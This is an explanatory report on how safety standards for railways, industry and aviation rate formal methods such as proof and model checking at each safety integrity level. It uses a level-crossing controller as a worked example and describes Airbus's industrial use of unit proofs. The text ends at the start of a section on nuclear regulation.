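# Why safety standards recommend formal methods but do not require them, and what a requirement would change

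## What are formal methods, and what does a safety integrity level demand of software?

Formal methods are techniques that use mathematics and logic to specify software and to establish its properties. Engineers use them mostly where a programming mistake could kill people, as in railway signalling, aircraft controls and reactor protection. Developers in these industries follow safety standards, which set out how to specify, build, check and maintain such systems. The broadest is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Committees for railways, process plants, machinery and cars have modelled their own standards on it. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how reliably they must work, and at the upper grades it recommends formal methods for the software but does not require them.

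### Random and systematic failure

Relays in a signalling cabinet wear out. Nobody can predict which one will fail next, but a manufacturer with records on many thousands of them can give a roughly accurate failure rate. IEC 61508 calls this kind of failure a random hardware failure, which Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* defines as a failure that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. Adding a second relay in parallel helps a great deal, because two relays rarely wear out in the same hour.

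Software fails because of mistakes in its specification, design or code, not because it wears out. Engineers call such failures systematic. *Systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines the term as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. Once the triggering conditions arise, the failure follows with a probability of 1, according to *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary. A spare unit does not help, because it runs the same program and fails in the same way on the same input. *Railway Applications* (2023), the European railway software standard EN 50716 from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, states that "[a]ny fault in software is systematic".

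These failures are deterministic, but they are harder to predict than wear, because a developer who knew which input would trigger the fault would fix it. According to a note in IEC 61508, quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but cannot do so for systematic failures, because they cannot easily foresee the events that lead to them.

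### The four safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 (most demanding) for how reliably a safety function must work. It applies to a function, such as "close the valve when the pressure passes the limit", and only loosely to the equipment that performs it. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a compendium for students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the two scales IEC 61508 uses to express the reliability target.

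The scale depends on how often the function has to act. If it is needed less than once a year on average, as an emergency shutdown valve may be, it works in low-demand mode, and the target is an average probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed once a year or more, or runs all the time as part of normal operation, the target is an average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The last column below converts that frequency into years of continuous running.

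| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Years of running per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 |

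In Lundteigen's SIL 2 example, a function with a failure probability of 0.005 may fail at most once in 200 demands. If the dangerous situation arises once a year, the function reduces the hazardous outcome to once in 200 years. SIL 4 is rare. Some industries exclude it because they doubt that anyone can build and run a function that reliable. Railway signalling relies on it heavily because few other systems share the risk.

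These calculated failure probabilities are of little direct use to a programmer because, as Lundteigen points out, they exclude some kinds of failure and give no guidance on how to write software. (Whether a proof can be turned into a failure rate is disputed.) The level therefore also sets how much rigour the developer must apply. CENELEC defines the software integrity level as the classification that determines which techniques and measures the developer has to apply, and it lists techniques for each level in tables. Such tables give formal methods ratings like "highly recommended", so a developer may use something else if they can justify it.

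The railway tables require the same software techniques for SIL 1 and SIL 2. They also require the same techniques for SIL 3 and SIL 4, even though a function at SIL 4 has to be ten times as reliable as one at SIL 3.

### A level crossing, tested and proved

The IEC's technical specification IEC TS 61508-3-2, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), describes formal methods as the use of mathematical and logical techniques to specify, assess, design and verify software. CENELEC adds that verification is formal when each step follows from a rule of inference, so that a machine can check it.

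At a level crossing, the barrier must be down whenever a train is in the section. One sensor signals each time a train enters the section, and another signals each time one leaves. A programmer writes the obvious controller, which lowers the barrier on an entry signal and raises it on an exit signal. A tester sends a hundred trains through, one at a time, and the controller passes every test.

It is still wrong, because if a second train enters before the first has left, the first train's exit raises the barrier while the second is still in the section. One test would expose the fault if somebody thought of it. But each test runs the program on only one sequence of events, and there are about 155 million possible sequences of just thirty entries and exits. Four families of formal method approach the problem differently.

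**Formal specification** means writing the requirement in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, such as Z, VDM or B. If *n* is the number of trains in the section, the rule becomes "if *n* > 0, then barrier = down". Just writing the specification can reveal gaps. When the designers describe the controller as a set of states, with an action for every input in every state, they have to decide what happens if an exit signal arrives when the section is supposedly empty, which the English sentence left open.

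**Model checking** automates the search. The tool explores every state that a model of the system can reach, and if one of them breaks the rule, it prints the events that led there. For this controller, it prints the sequence entry, entry, exit. Real systems can have an enormous number of states, which makes the method hard to apply. Engineers therefore shrink the model, for instance by allowing at most four trains, but the result then holds only for up to four trains.

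**Deductive proof** has no such limit. Suppose the programmer repairs the controller by adding a counter, *c*. An entry signal adds one to *c* and lowers the barrier. An exit signal subtracts one and raises the barrier only if *c* is then zero. To prove the rule, the engineer looks for a statement that is true at the start and that every event preserves. The rule alone is not enough, because it does not mention the counter. This stronger statement works: *c* = *n*, and if *c* > 0 the barrier is down.

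- At the start the section is empty, *c* and *n* are both zero, and the statement holds.
- An entry raises *c* and *n* by one each and lowers the barrier, so the statement still holds.
- An exit reduces *c* and *n* by one each. If trains remain, the barrier stays down. If none remain, the barrier may rise, and the rule permits it.

There are no other events, so a dozen words of algebra prove that the rule holds after any of the 155 million sequences and any longer one. But a person or a sophisticated tool first had to find the stronger statement. Proofs of real programs work the same way. They put assertions before and after each piece of code and show that if the first is true when the code starts, the second is true when it finishes.

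**Abstract interpretation** analyses the program text, replacing exact values with approximations, such as the range in which a variable must lie. It is suited to finding run-time errors, which occur while a program executes, such as division by zero or numeric overflow. If the programmer stores *c* in eight bits, its maximum value is 255, and the analysis will report that one more train could overflow it. This is a false alarm because no such section holds 256 trains, but the engineer has to supply that fact. Under the IEC definition, the method's results are sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it does not. Many tools for static analysis, the general name for examining code without running it, offer no such guarantee.

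A real signalling program has far more states than this one. CENELEC observes that engineers rarely examine the whole state space, except for the critical components of safety-critical systems. More often they prove properties of a high-level design, or of the few components that matter most.

### What a proof rests on

The counter proof is correct, and a train could still meet a car on this crossing.

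The specification may be wrong. In the algebra, the barrier is down the moment the controller commands it. A real arm takes several seconds to lower, so if the section begins too close to the road, the train arrives before the barrier is down. The rule also does not cover a car trapped between the barriers, and a controller that never raised the barrier would satisfy it.

The hardware may not behave as the proof assumes. The step *c* = *n* depends on sensors that report every train exactly once. If a sensor misses an entry or a memory fault alters *c*, the equality no longer holds and the whole argument fails.

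The engineer's proof is about source code, but the processor runs object code, which a faulty compiler may have produced incorrectly. CENELEC puts compilers in T3, its most sensitive class of tools, because their output goes into the running system. Static analysis tools belong to class T2 because an error in one can hide a defect but cannot create one. Provers can also be faulty and accept false proofs. Developers address these risks through tool qualification, which means showing that a tool can be trusted for the part it plays in the safety argument. Checking a proof by hand is not always an alternative. According to the IEC specification, a complete proof can be too complex for an assessor, the independent judge of the product, to check reliably.

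The introduction to EN 50716 says that nobody yet knows how to prove a safety-related program of any real complexity free of faults, while its annex of techniques describes formal proof as a way to prove a program correct without running it. Both statements can be true because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the introduction refers especially to faults in specification and design. Tests on the real equipment can catch some problems that the proof doesn't cover, such as a slow barrier arm or a bad compiler, which is a good reason to keep testing a program after proving it.

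### Who writes the standards, and what gives them force

Committees drawn largely from industry write the safety standards. The IEC's members are national committees. Their experts draft the text, and the committees vote to approve it. Companies can take part through industry groups such as the 61508 Association, which nominates members to the British subcommittee (The 61508 Association, *Standards Development*). The work is slow. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and voting on its successor closed on 13 November 2026, according to the project listing from the IEC (2026).

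These documents are not binding on their own. The IEC describes its publications as "recommendations for international use", and it does not certify products. Much of the documents' force comes from contracts. Gofore (2025), a consultancy, notes that IEC 61508 has no harmonised status under any EU directive, yet developers use it widely. One reason is that the process industry's standard for plant owners assumes that the components they buy have a certificate to IEC 61508 or a documented record of use. Independent firms such as the TÜV companies and exida issue the certificates. Regulators add pressure too, because in many sectors a supplier cannot sell a product without evidence of safety. After an accident, a court may use the recognised standard to judge what a careful developer would have done.

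A voluntary standard can acquire legal effect, as EN 50716 has for European railways. Directive (EU) 2016/797 sets essential requirements for the rail system in broad terms, and technical specifications adopted as EU regulations fill in the detail. An annex to EN 50716 describes the standard as "one voluntary means of conforming" to parts of those requirements. The European Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal on 6 March 2025, with *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/424* (2025). This citation gives a supplier who follows the standard a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities take the legal requirements within the standard's scope as met unless someone shows otherwise. A supplier may choose another route, but then has to demonstrate compliance in full.

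On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice recognised this legal effect when it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies giving people access to them. The campaign groups Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know had brought the case against the Commission. In a decision that October, the European Commission (2024) acknowledged that such standards may be subject to access requests. A copy of EN 50716 from the Norwegian standards body has the case number on every page.

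EN 50716 is part of EU law, but it is optional. The current rules for signalling, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026), list it as "an appropriate means" of complying with the required risk management process. By contrast, the next table in the regulation has the word "mandatory" in its heading, and it contains a single standard, on the competence of testing laboratories.

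## How can software reach the highest integrity level without a proof?

IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50716 both rate formal proof "highly recommended" at SIL 4, and both let a developer leave it out. IEC 61508 advises, but does not require, the developer to agree the reasons for leaving it out with the assessor. Under EN 50716, the developer can choose a set of techniques that CENELEC has approved in advance, and the assessor has to accept the choice. A supplier can therefore take a signalling product to SIL 4 using tests, reviews and diagrams instead of a proof.

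### What each rating obliges a developer to do

Both standards contain tables that rate each technique at each integrity level. The IEC (1997) defined four ratings in a late draft of the software part of IEC 61508. CENELEC uses the same four ratings and adds "mandatory".

| Rating | Meaning | Duty of a developer who departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| M (EN 50716 only) | Mandatory | No departure allowed |
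| HR | Highly recommended | Give reasons for leaving the technique out |
| R | Recommended, but less strongly than HR | None |
| – | No recommendation either way | None |
| NR | Not recommended | Give reasons for using the technique |

IEC 61508 is less strict than the railway standard about giving reasons for omitting an HR technique. Under IEC 61508, the developer "should" set out the rationale during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. Standards writers use "should" for advice and "shall" for obligations. The automation company Omron, in *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, therefore describes giving reasons as a recommendation, although the developer does have to document which techniques it chose. CENELEC's railway standard uses "shall", and the reasons have to go into the software quality assurance plan or a document that the plan refers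 to.

Acceptable reasons for not using formal methods are easy to find. Omron's list of factors that should guide the choice of techniques includes the developers' competence and experience and the size or complexity of the application. Under the IEC draft, the assessor should consider whether developers use "methods, languages and tools they fully understand". A team that has never written a proof can fairly argue that it should not learn how on a SIL 4 product.

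According to the IEC draft, HR techniques are more effective than R techniques, other things being equal, at preventing systematic faults or controlling those that remain. But the drafters also acknowledged that no algorithm for combining techniques would be correct for every application, and that choosing techniques from the tables does not guarantee the required integrity.

### Formal methods in IEC 61508

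Formal methods have the same ratings wherever they appear in the IEC draft. There is no recommendation at SIL 1, R at SIL 2 and 3, and HR only at SIL 4. These are the rows that matter most:

| Activity | Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Semi-formal methods | R | R | HR | HR |
| Requirements | Formal methods | – | R | R | HR |
| Detailed design | Structured methods | HR | HR | HR | HR |
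| Detailed design | Semi-formal methods | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Detailed design | Formal methods | – | R | R | HR |
| Verification | Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |
| Verification | Static analysis | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Verification | Dynamic analysis and testing | R | HR | HR | HR |

For requirements and design, semi-formal and formal methods are alternatives, and a developer has to use only one of them. The IEC marks alternatives with a letter after the row number, so in the requirements table semi-formal methods are 2a and formal methods are 2b. Semi-formal methods are notations such as state diagrams, sequence diagrams and decision tables, which have fixed symbols but usually leave part of their meaning open to interpretation. A developer who draws a state diagram for a SIL 4 function has met this line of the table and does not have to justify omitting a formal specification.

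Verification is stricter. Formal proof, static analysis and dynamic testing (running the code) have separate numbers, and all three are HR at SIL 4, so doing static analysis does not address the recommendation for formal proof. A developer who leaves out the proof should give a rationale. LDRA, a supplier of software testing tools, reproduces these ratings in a paper on the standard. Still, the IEC (2000) accepts alternative measures in its guidelines for applying the standard, "provided justification is documented during safety planning".

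Accounts of these ratings differ on whether HR begins at SIL 3 or SIL 4, mostly because they describe different standards. *The formal methods in the Operational Safety process* (2020), by the French engineering company CLEARSY, gives SIL 4 for IEC 61508 and SIL 3 and 4 for EN 50128, the railway standard that EN 50716 replaced. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) gives the same level for IEC 61508, and *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (2021) gives the same levels for EN 50128.

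The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, still appears to recommend formal methods more strongly at SIL 4 than at SIL 3, judging by the template that The 61508 Association (2016) publishes for assessors. At SIL 3, an assessor using the template looks for specification tools or semi-formal methods. At SIL 4, the assessor also looks for evidence that "a formal method has been employed to specify the software safety function". An assessor who followed the template would therefore ask more of a SIL 4 developer than the standard's tables require. But the template calls only for a formal specification and a systematic analysis of it, and a developer could supply both without proving anything about the code.

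An annex to the 2010 edition also grades how rigorously a technique establishes a property. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2015), the association's companion guide, quotes the scale. The lowest grade is for techniques with few or no objective acceptance criteria, such as field trials. The middle grade is for techniques with objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as tests with measured coverage. The highest grade is for "objective systematic reasoning that the required property is achieved", such as formal proof. The annex suggests the lowest grade for SIL 1 and 2, the middle grade where available for SIL 3, and the "highest rigour available" for SIL 4.

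Read literally, that last phrase would call for a proof at SIL 4 wherever a suitable method exists. But it has little force because the annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. Under the guide, developers may use other techniques if the assessor finds them appropriate. According to the guide, its coverage of SIL 4 is also incomplete and needs further work before anyone uses it for such systems.

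The IEC's worked examples show how little proof its experts expected below SIL 4. The IEC guidelines of 2000 fill in the tables for two imaginary projects. The first is a SIL 2 program for an industrial controller, written in a restricted language, and its entry for formal proof is "not used". The second is a SIL 3 system with more than 30,000 lines of new code and over 100,000 lines in total. Its developers use formal methods for requirements "only exceptionally", do not use them for the architecture, and apply formal proof only to "some very basic classes". This is partly because they have no source code for the operating systems or the commercial mathematical routines, so they cannot prove that code correct. Interface testing is highly recommended at SIL 3, but its entry is also "not used", with no reason given. The guidelines give no example for SIL 4, the only level at which formal proof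 is highly recommended.

Even a developer who wants to follow the recommendation may not know what would satisfy it. Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist, argues in *The Use of Formal Methods* that the entry is not comparable with others in the tables, because "formal methods" is a whole class of techniques while a reliability block diagram is a specific one. If an experienced engineer writes the requirements and the design in formal logic and proves with a theorem prover that the design meets each requirement, most people would agree that the engineer has used formal methods. If a summer intern does the same exercise for course credit, Ladkin thinks the claim is more doubtful, although the developer can tick the same box. He answers "maybe" when the engineer draws the design in UML, a diagram language without a fully precise meaning, and generates the C code automatically.

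Ladkin and the Finsbury Group, an informal circle of software engineers, listed 26 tasks for which mature mathematical methods exist, from writing a formal requirements specification to calculating a program's longest possible running time. An assessor could ask whether the developer had done each one. The IEC's technical specification (2024) has an annex of specific techniques and tools.

### Approved combinations in EN 50716

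In the railway standard, notes under some of the tables list approved combinations of techniques. If a developer uses one of these combinations, along with any mandatory techniques, CENELEC says the assessor "shall accept them as valid" and check only that the developer has applied them correctly. A developer may also justify a different set, which the assessor "may find" acceptable. The approved combinations are the commercially safe choice, so a technique's omission from them matters as much as its rating.

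For the verification of individual components, formal proof is HR at SIL 3 and 4. CENELEC approves two combinations at those levels:

- formal proof, dynamic analysis and testing, and test coverage
- static analysis, dynamic analysis and testing, and test coverage

Developers can thus use static analysis instead of proof. The combinations also give them little incentive to choose proof, because the testing and coverage measurement are the same either way. A proof saves them only the static analysis, which is usually much less work than the proof. There are good technical reasons to keep testing a proved program, as the slow barrier arm and the faulty compiler showed, but the standard does not reduce the required testing at all.

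Formal methods for requirements and design are among the thirteen techniques in the "modelling" table. Ten of the thirteen are HR at SIL 4, including data flow diagrams, finite state machines, sequence diagrams and formal methods. The developer has to define and follow some guidance for modelling and choose at least one of the ten, so a finite state machine can be used without a formal method.

The third place is application data. A signalling supplier typically writes one general program and configures it for each site with data on the tracks, points and signals there. A mistake in the data can be as dangerous as a mistake in the code. Formal proof that the data are correct is HR at SIL 3 and 4, but neither approved combination includes it. One combination consists of tabular specification, functional testing, checklists and formal design reviews, where "formal" means only that the reviews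 follow a set procedure. The other consists of a domain-specific language, simulation, functional testing, checklists and Fagan inspection, a structured way of reading through documents to find errors. The committee rates tabular specification, domain-specific languages and Fagan inspection only R, below formal proof, yet each approved combination includes at least one of them and omits proof. A developer who proves the data correct gets no credit for it towards an approved combination.

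EN 50128:2011 also recommended formal methods without requiring them. Slides hosted by SPRi, a Korean software policy institute, describe their use in both specification and verification, with a rating of HR at SIL 3 and 4. In EN 50716, the requirements table has only three rows (modelling, structured methodology and decision tables), so developers select formal methods from the modelling table. They are rated HR there from SIL 1 upwards, which covers more levels than before. The recommendation is probably no stronger in practice, and may be slightly weaker for requirements and design, because nine other techniques have the same rating and any one of them is enough. Formal proof has its own row for the verification of components.

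### A complete route to SIL 4

Suppose a supplier wants to build the level-crossing controller to SIL 4 under EN 50716 without a formal proof. The table below gives one set of choices that CENELEC allows.

| Phase | Techniques | Why they are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Description in plain language, finite state machine | One listed technique is the minimum |
| Architecture | Defensive programming, error-detecting codes, fully defined interfaces, structured methodology, fault detection and diagnosis | Approved combination |
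| Design and coding | Finite state machine, modular approach, components, design and coding standards | Approved combination |
| Component verification | Static analysis, dynamic analysis and testing, test coverage | Approved combination |
| Integration | Dynamic analysis and testing, performance testing | The table has no other rows |
| Test of the whole software | Dynamic analysis and testing, performance testing | Both mandatory; modelling is only R |
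| Application data | Tabular specification, functional testing, checklists, formal design reviews | Approved combination |
| Quality assurance | Quality system, configuration management, traceability, data recording, checklists | Every mandatory row, and proof is not listed |
| Maintenance | Impact analysis, data recording | Both mandatory; no other rows |

The engineers first describe the crossing in ordinary language and draw a state diagram, with states such as "section empty, barrier up" and "section occupied, barrier down". Running a model checker on the diagram would count as using a formal method, but the standard does not require it.

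In the architecture, defensive programming means the software checks for implausible events, such as an exit signal when the count of trains is already zero. Error-detecting codes add extra bits to each sensor message so the controller can recognise a corrupted one. Fault detection and diagnosis covers failures such as a dead sensor. Some of these measures deal with problems that the proof of the counter assumed would not occur.

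The programmers then divide the software into modules with fully defined interfaces and write it to a coding standard that controls the use of global variables, which any part of a program can change. For static analysis, the supplier can use all four techniques in the relevant table. Control flow analysis checks the structure of the code for faults such as sections that can never run, and data flow analysis checks for faults such as variables that the program reads before setting them. Engineers use software error effect analysis to consider what would happen if a component went wrong, and in a walkthrough or design review they go through the work together. A supplier could also use a sound analyser based on abstract interpretation to prove that some run-time errors are absent, but the table does not call for one.

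For dynamic testing, the highly recommended techniques are boundary values, equivalence classes (groups of inputs that the program should treat alike) and tests based on the structure of the code. The supplier also has to measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. At SIL 4, one recommended measure combines branches (each outcome of each decision) with compound conditions (decisions that depend on several conditions at once). CENELEC sets no minimum percentage and observes that a high one is usually difficult to achieve. The supplier has to show by other means, such as static analysis from the same table, that any code it cannot practicably test is correct. The standard uses "correct" loosely here, because none of the four techniques there can establish that a program does what its specification requires.

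Full coverage would not have exposed the original fault in the crossing controller. A single passing train makes the program take every branch and path, so the supplier could report 100% coverage even though the barrier still rose in front of a second train.

Other parts of the route might well catch the fault. A tester who grouped the inputs by the number of trains already in the section would try the case of two trains. A designer drawing the state diagram would have to decide what an entry signal means when the barrier is already down. But both depend on somebody thinking about the second train. An engineer trying to prove the rule would find the problem without anticipating it, because the proof would fail at the exit step.

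The supplier must also produce the documents listed in the documentation table. The table has 47 items, from plans and specifications to test reports. All are HR at SIL 4, and none is a proof. Because formal proof is HR, the quality assurance plan should record why the supplier used static analysis instead. A reference to the approved combination should be enough.

CENELEC still expects assessors on this route to evaluate the competence of the staff, audit the development, and give a professional opinion on whether the software is fit for its intended use. An assessor could object that the state diagram is wrong, the tests are inadequate, or the reviewers missed obvious mistakes. But in phases with an approved combination of techniques, the assessor cannot reject the chosen combination for not including proof. In the other phases, proof is either absent from the table or only one of several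 ways to meet the minimum.

### The techniques that are mandatory

At SIL 4, CENELEC requires dynamic testing of components and of the whole software, performance testing, modular design, a coding standard, fully defined interfaces and configuration management. It also requires traceability, which means that developers must be able to follow each requirement through the design and the code to the tests that check it. The table of programming languages, for developers who select that technique, requires a language with documented and defined operational semantics, meaning an exact account of what each construct does when it runs. Anyone proving properties of source code needs such an account, so the committee requires one precondition of proof but leaves the proof itself optional.

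Many ratings rise by one step between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Dynamic testing of components, coding standards and traceability go from highly recommended to mandatory, while formal proof goes from recommended to highly recommended. The committee therefore ranks proof as more important as the danger grows, but because proof starts one step lower, it is not mandatory even at the highest integrity level.

Unlike the railway standard, the 1997 draft of IEC 61508 does not rate any technique M (mandatory). It does not require proof because its general policy is to leave techniques open to justification. The railway committee made many other techniques mandatory but chose not to do so for proof.

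A mandatory rating need not tie developers to a particular method. Performance testing is mandatory at SIL 3 and 4, but the three techniques listed under it are only highly recommended. CENELEC explains in a note that a developer may use a technique outside the list if it can give a rationale. The committee could require formal verification in the same way and let the developer choose between model checking, deductive proof and abstract interpretation.

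## How do aviation, nuclear power, cars and medical devices treat formal methods?

None of these four sectors has a general rule requiring proof. Civil aviation gives developers the most reason to produce a proof, because it can replace certain tests. Nuclear regulators accept proofs as evidence but attach conditions. The car standard weakly recommends formal verification, and the medical device standard lets manufacturers choose their techniques.

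### Aviation: objectives instead of rated techniques

Most developers of airborne software seek approval by following DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued in 2011. It grades software from level E to level A, the most demanding. It lists objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with the design, rather than rating techniques in tables as IEC 61508 does. Developers submit their plans for meeting these objectives to the certification authority.

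The previous edition, DO-178B, dates from 1992 and provided only for testing as a way to verify the finished program. A developer who preferred a proof had to justify it to the authority as an alternative method. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), usually called DO-333, lets developers get credit for formal methods "without providing justification for them as an alternative method", according to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a study that NASA published. Developers may use formal methods for a few objectives or as "the primary source of evidence" for many (DO-333, quoted in Moy and Ledinot, *Testing or Formal Verification*, 2013).

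The supplement still includes testing. Brown, Delseny and colleagues described the draft in a 2010 paper, *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, on behalf of the subgroup writing it. They expected testing to "always remain mandatory" for the executable program, with proof replacing only part of the testing.

### One objective, step by step

In DO-178C, high-level requirements describe what the software does, and low-level requirements describe what each piece of it does. Programmers write source code to meet the low-level requirements, and a compiler turns it into executable code. One objective of the standard is to show that the executable code complies with the low-level requirements. Developers usually meet this objective with unit tests, which run one function at a time.

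To use a proof instead, an engineer first writes the low-level requirement as a contract, a precise statement of what the function may assume and what it must deliver. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, give an example from real Airbus software. The function reports whether a memory transfer has finished, and it finds out by reading a hardware register that contains a "busy" bit and an "error" bit. Its contract has four parts:

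- The function reads the register exactly once.
- If the busy bit is set, it returns "busy".
- If the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set, it returns "transfer error".
- If both bits are clear, it returns "OK".

The first part matters because the hardware can change the register at any moment. A function that read the register twice might take the busy bit from one state and the error bit from another, and a test would reveal this only if the register changed between the two reads.

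A programmer then writes the function in C, and a proof tool called Frama-C tries to show that the code meets the contract for every possible input. It succeeded for this function without human help. But the developer has not yet met the objective, because the proof depends on several other things.

DO-333 accepts only sound analyses, which never report that a property holds when it does not. This excludes many popular static analysis tools.

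**The tool needs qualification.** Airbus qualified its first formal tools because a faulty prover could miss a defect that a unit test would have found. Qualification covers a tool only in a defined context, which includes its settings, the processor, the operating system and the libraries. The number of contexts to document and maintain can therefore grow very quickly. Airbus now has software that checks whether a tool is qualified for the machine and settings in use, and runs the qualification tests if not.

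The contract must match what the engineers meant. If someone translated it from ordinary language, a reviewer has to confirm that the formal version is at least as strict as the original. Brown and colleagues warn that this is difficult when the two are very different.

**The assumptions must hold.** A proof may assume that a sensor reading stays within a certain range. The developer has to understand and justify every assumption. Airbus checks some of them with Astrée, which analyses the complete program using abstract interpretation.

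**The compiler must preserve the proved properties.** The objective applies to executable code, so a proof about source code is not enough on its own. Airbus at first analysed the compiler's output to show that the properties still held. It later adopted CompCert, a compiler whose developers proved mathematically that its output behaves as the source code does.

**Something must replace test coverage.** Developers who test have to measure coverage, which makes no sense for a proof because a proof does not run the code. But the measurement has uses beyond exposing missing tests, because code that no test reaches may point to a missing requirement or serve no purpose at all. DO-333 therefore substitutes four checks, which Moy and Ledinot describe:

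- The developer has verified every requirement completely and justified the assumptions.
- The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- No output depends on an input that the design does not mention.
- The program contains no code that the developer cannot trace to a requirement.

The second check is easy in the Airbus example because two bits have only four combinations, and the three cases in the contract cover each combination exactly once. The check is harder for a whole system, and no formal method can detect every requirement that the engineers forgot.

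The fourth check is for code that can never run. Even when a function is fully proved, the developer has to make this check by review or by an analysis that is not formal. Moy and Ledinot explain that any tool practical enough to use would miss some of this code, which would make it unsound, and DO-178C does not accept unsound tools.

After all this, an aircraft developer can drop the unit tests for the function, but still has to test how the functions work together on the real hardware. The railway standard does not let developers drop unit tests in this way.

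### Airbus's unit proofs

Airbus had been replacing unit tests with proofs for almost a decade before DO-333 appeared. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, reports that the company has used the technique industrially since 2002. Airbus began with a tool called Caveat and had to persuade the authorities to accept proof as an alternative method under DO-178B. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, by Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, describes how Airbus introduced the technique on a critical application for the A380, changing only the design phase and the unit verification. The company later used unit proofs on the A400M military transport and the A350.

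For years the savings were limited because engineers still wrote most low-level requirements in informal pseudo-code and had to do a lot of extra work to prepare inputs for the proof tools. Airbus then rebuilt its process around formal design languages. Its software can now generate either the setting for a proof or the checks for a test from the same contract, so engineers can choose proof or testing for each function without changing the design. They test assembly code and C code that is too awkward to prove, such as code that handles linked lists.

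*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) reports on two years of this process. About 60 developers had used it on three new products, and the certification authority had accepted their plans. The products contained 3,315 C functions, of which the developers had proved 98.5% and tested the rest. Including the 230 assembly routines lowers the proved share to about 92%.

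Most of the proofs needed little human effort. Developers had to supply loop invariants (statements that stay true each time a loop repeats) for 10% of the C functions and finish part of a proof by hand for 2.3%. Each developer took a 12-day course first, and specialists were available to help. Airbus has made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it develops in-house.

Some developers wrote the contract after the code. This defeats part of the purpose, because a contract copied from faulty code will contain the same fault, and the proof will still succeed. Airbus responded with stricter process checks and better checklists for reviewers.

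The financial results are less certain. Verification accounted for about 70% of development costs under the old process, and Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues wrote that the company had not reached this target. They had no definite productivity figures but were very confident of a 50% gain. Half of them work for Airbus, and their paper describes the company's own process, so the forecast deserves some caution. Airbus's decision to make the process mandatory is better evidence that it pays, at least for a manufacturer with years of experience and its own tools.

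### How widely do developers use DO-333?

There seems to be no public count of projects that have claimed credit under DO-333, so the evidence of how widely it is used has to come from individual companies. Airbus is the clearest case. In 2018 it was preparing to use its new process on two large redesigns: the flight warning computer for its single-aisle jets and a multi-function computer for the regional aircraft maker ATR.

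The French manufacturer Dassault-Aviation has used proof more narrowly, on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. Its engineers wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred internal assumptions, most of them limits on the range of a number. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of these, and deductive proof the rest. Setting up the analysis took a specialist about a month, no less effort than the manual analysis it replaced, but it saved about one person-month on each later release. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists Dassault and Airbus as companies that replaced tests with proofs for certification. However, a Dassault engineer, writing with Moy, called the work experimental and said that it replaced human analysis, not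 tests.

Rockwell Collins, an American avionics supplier, used formal methods extensively to improve its requirements but claimed no certification credit for them. One requirement for a flight guidance system was that pressing the heading switch should select heading mode if it was not already on. Everyone involved thought this was correct and well understood, but a model checker found two exceptions. A higher-priority event could arrive at the same moment, and the inactive one of the aircraft's two guidance systems ignores the switch. The engineers corrected the requirement before anyone wrote the code. According to Heimdahl and colleagues, the final software went through testing with very few faults, which saved the company time and money. Developers can therefore benefit from formal methods without using them to replace any tests, and such projects would not appear in a count of DO-333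 credits.

Other American work under DO-333 has mostly been preparatory. NASA expected developers to need more guidance than the supplement gave them, so it commissioned *DO-333 Case Studies* under a 2012 contract with Boeing and Rockwell Collins. The studies apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system, but they do not cover a complete certification. Between 2014 and 2016, NASA also paid Rockwell Collins to simulate the qualification of a model checker called Kind 2. These exercises would have been less necessary if DO-333 had already been in routine use.

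### Nuclear power: conditions on those who choose proof

A nuclear operator has to convince its national regulator that a particular system is safe in a particular plant. A certificate from an outside firm can help but is not enough. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, sets out what eleven regulators and technical support organisations from nine countries expect. It is a common position, not a standard or a regulation, and deals mainly with the systems most critical to safety. The US regulator takes part in the task force's meetings and publishes the document as a technical reference, but does not endorse it for regulatory use.

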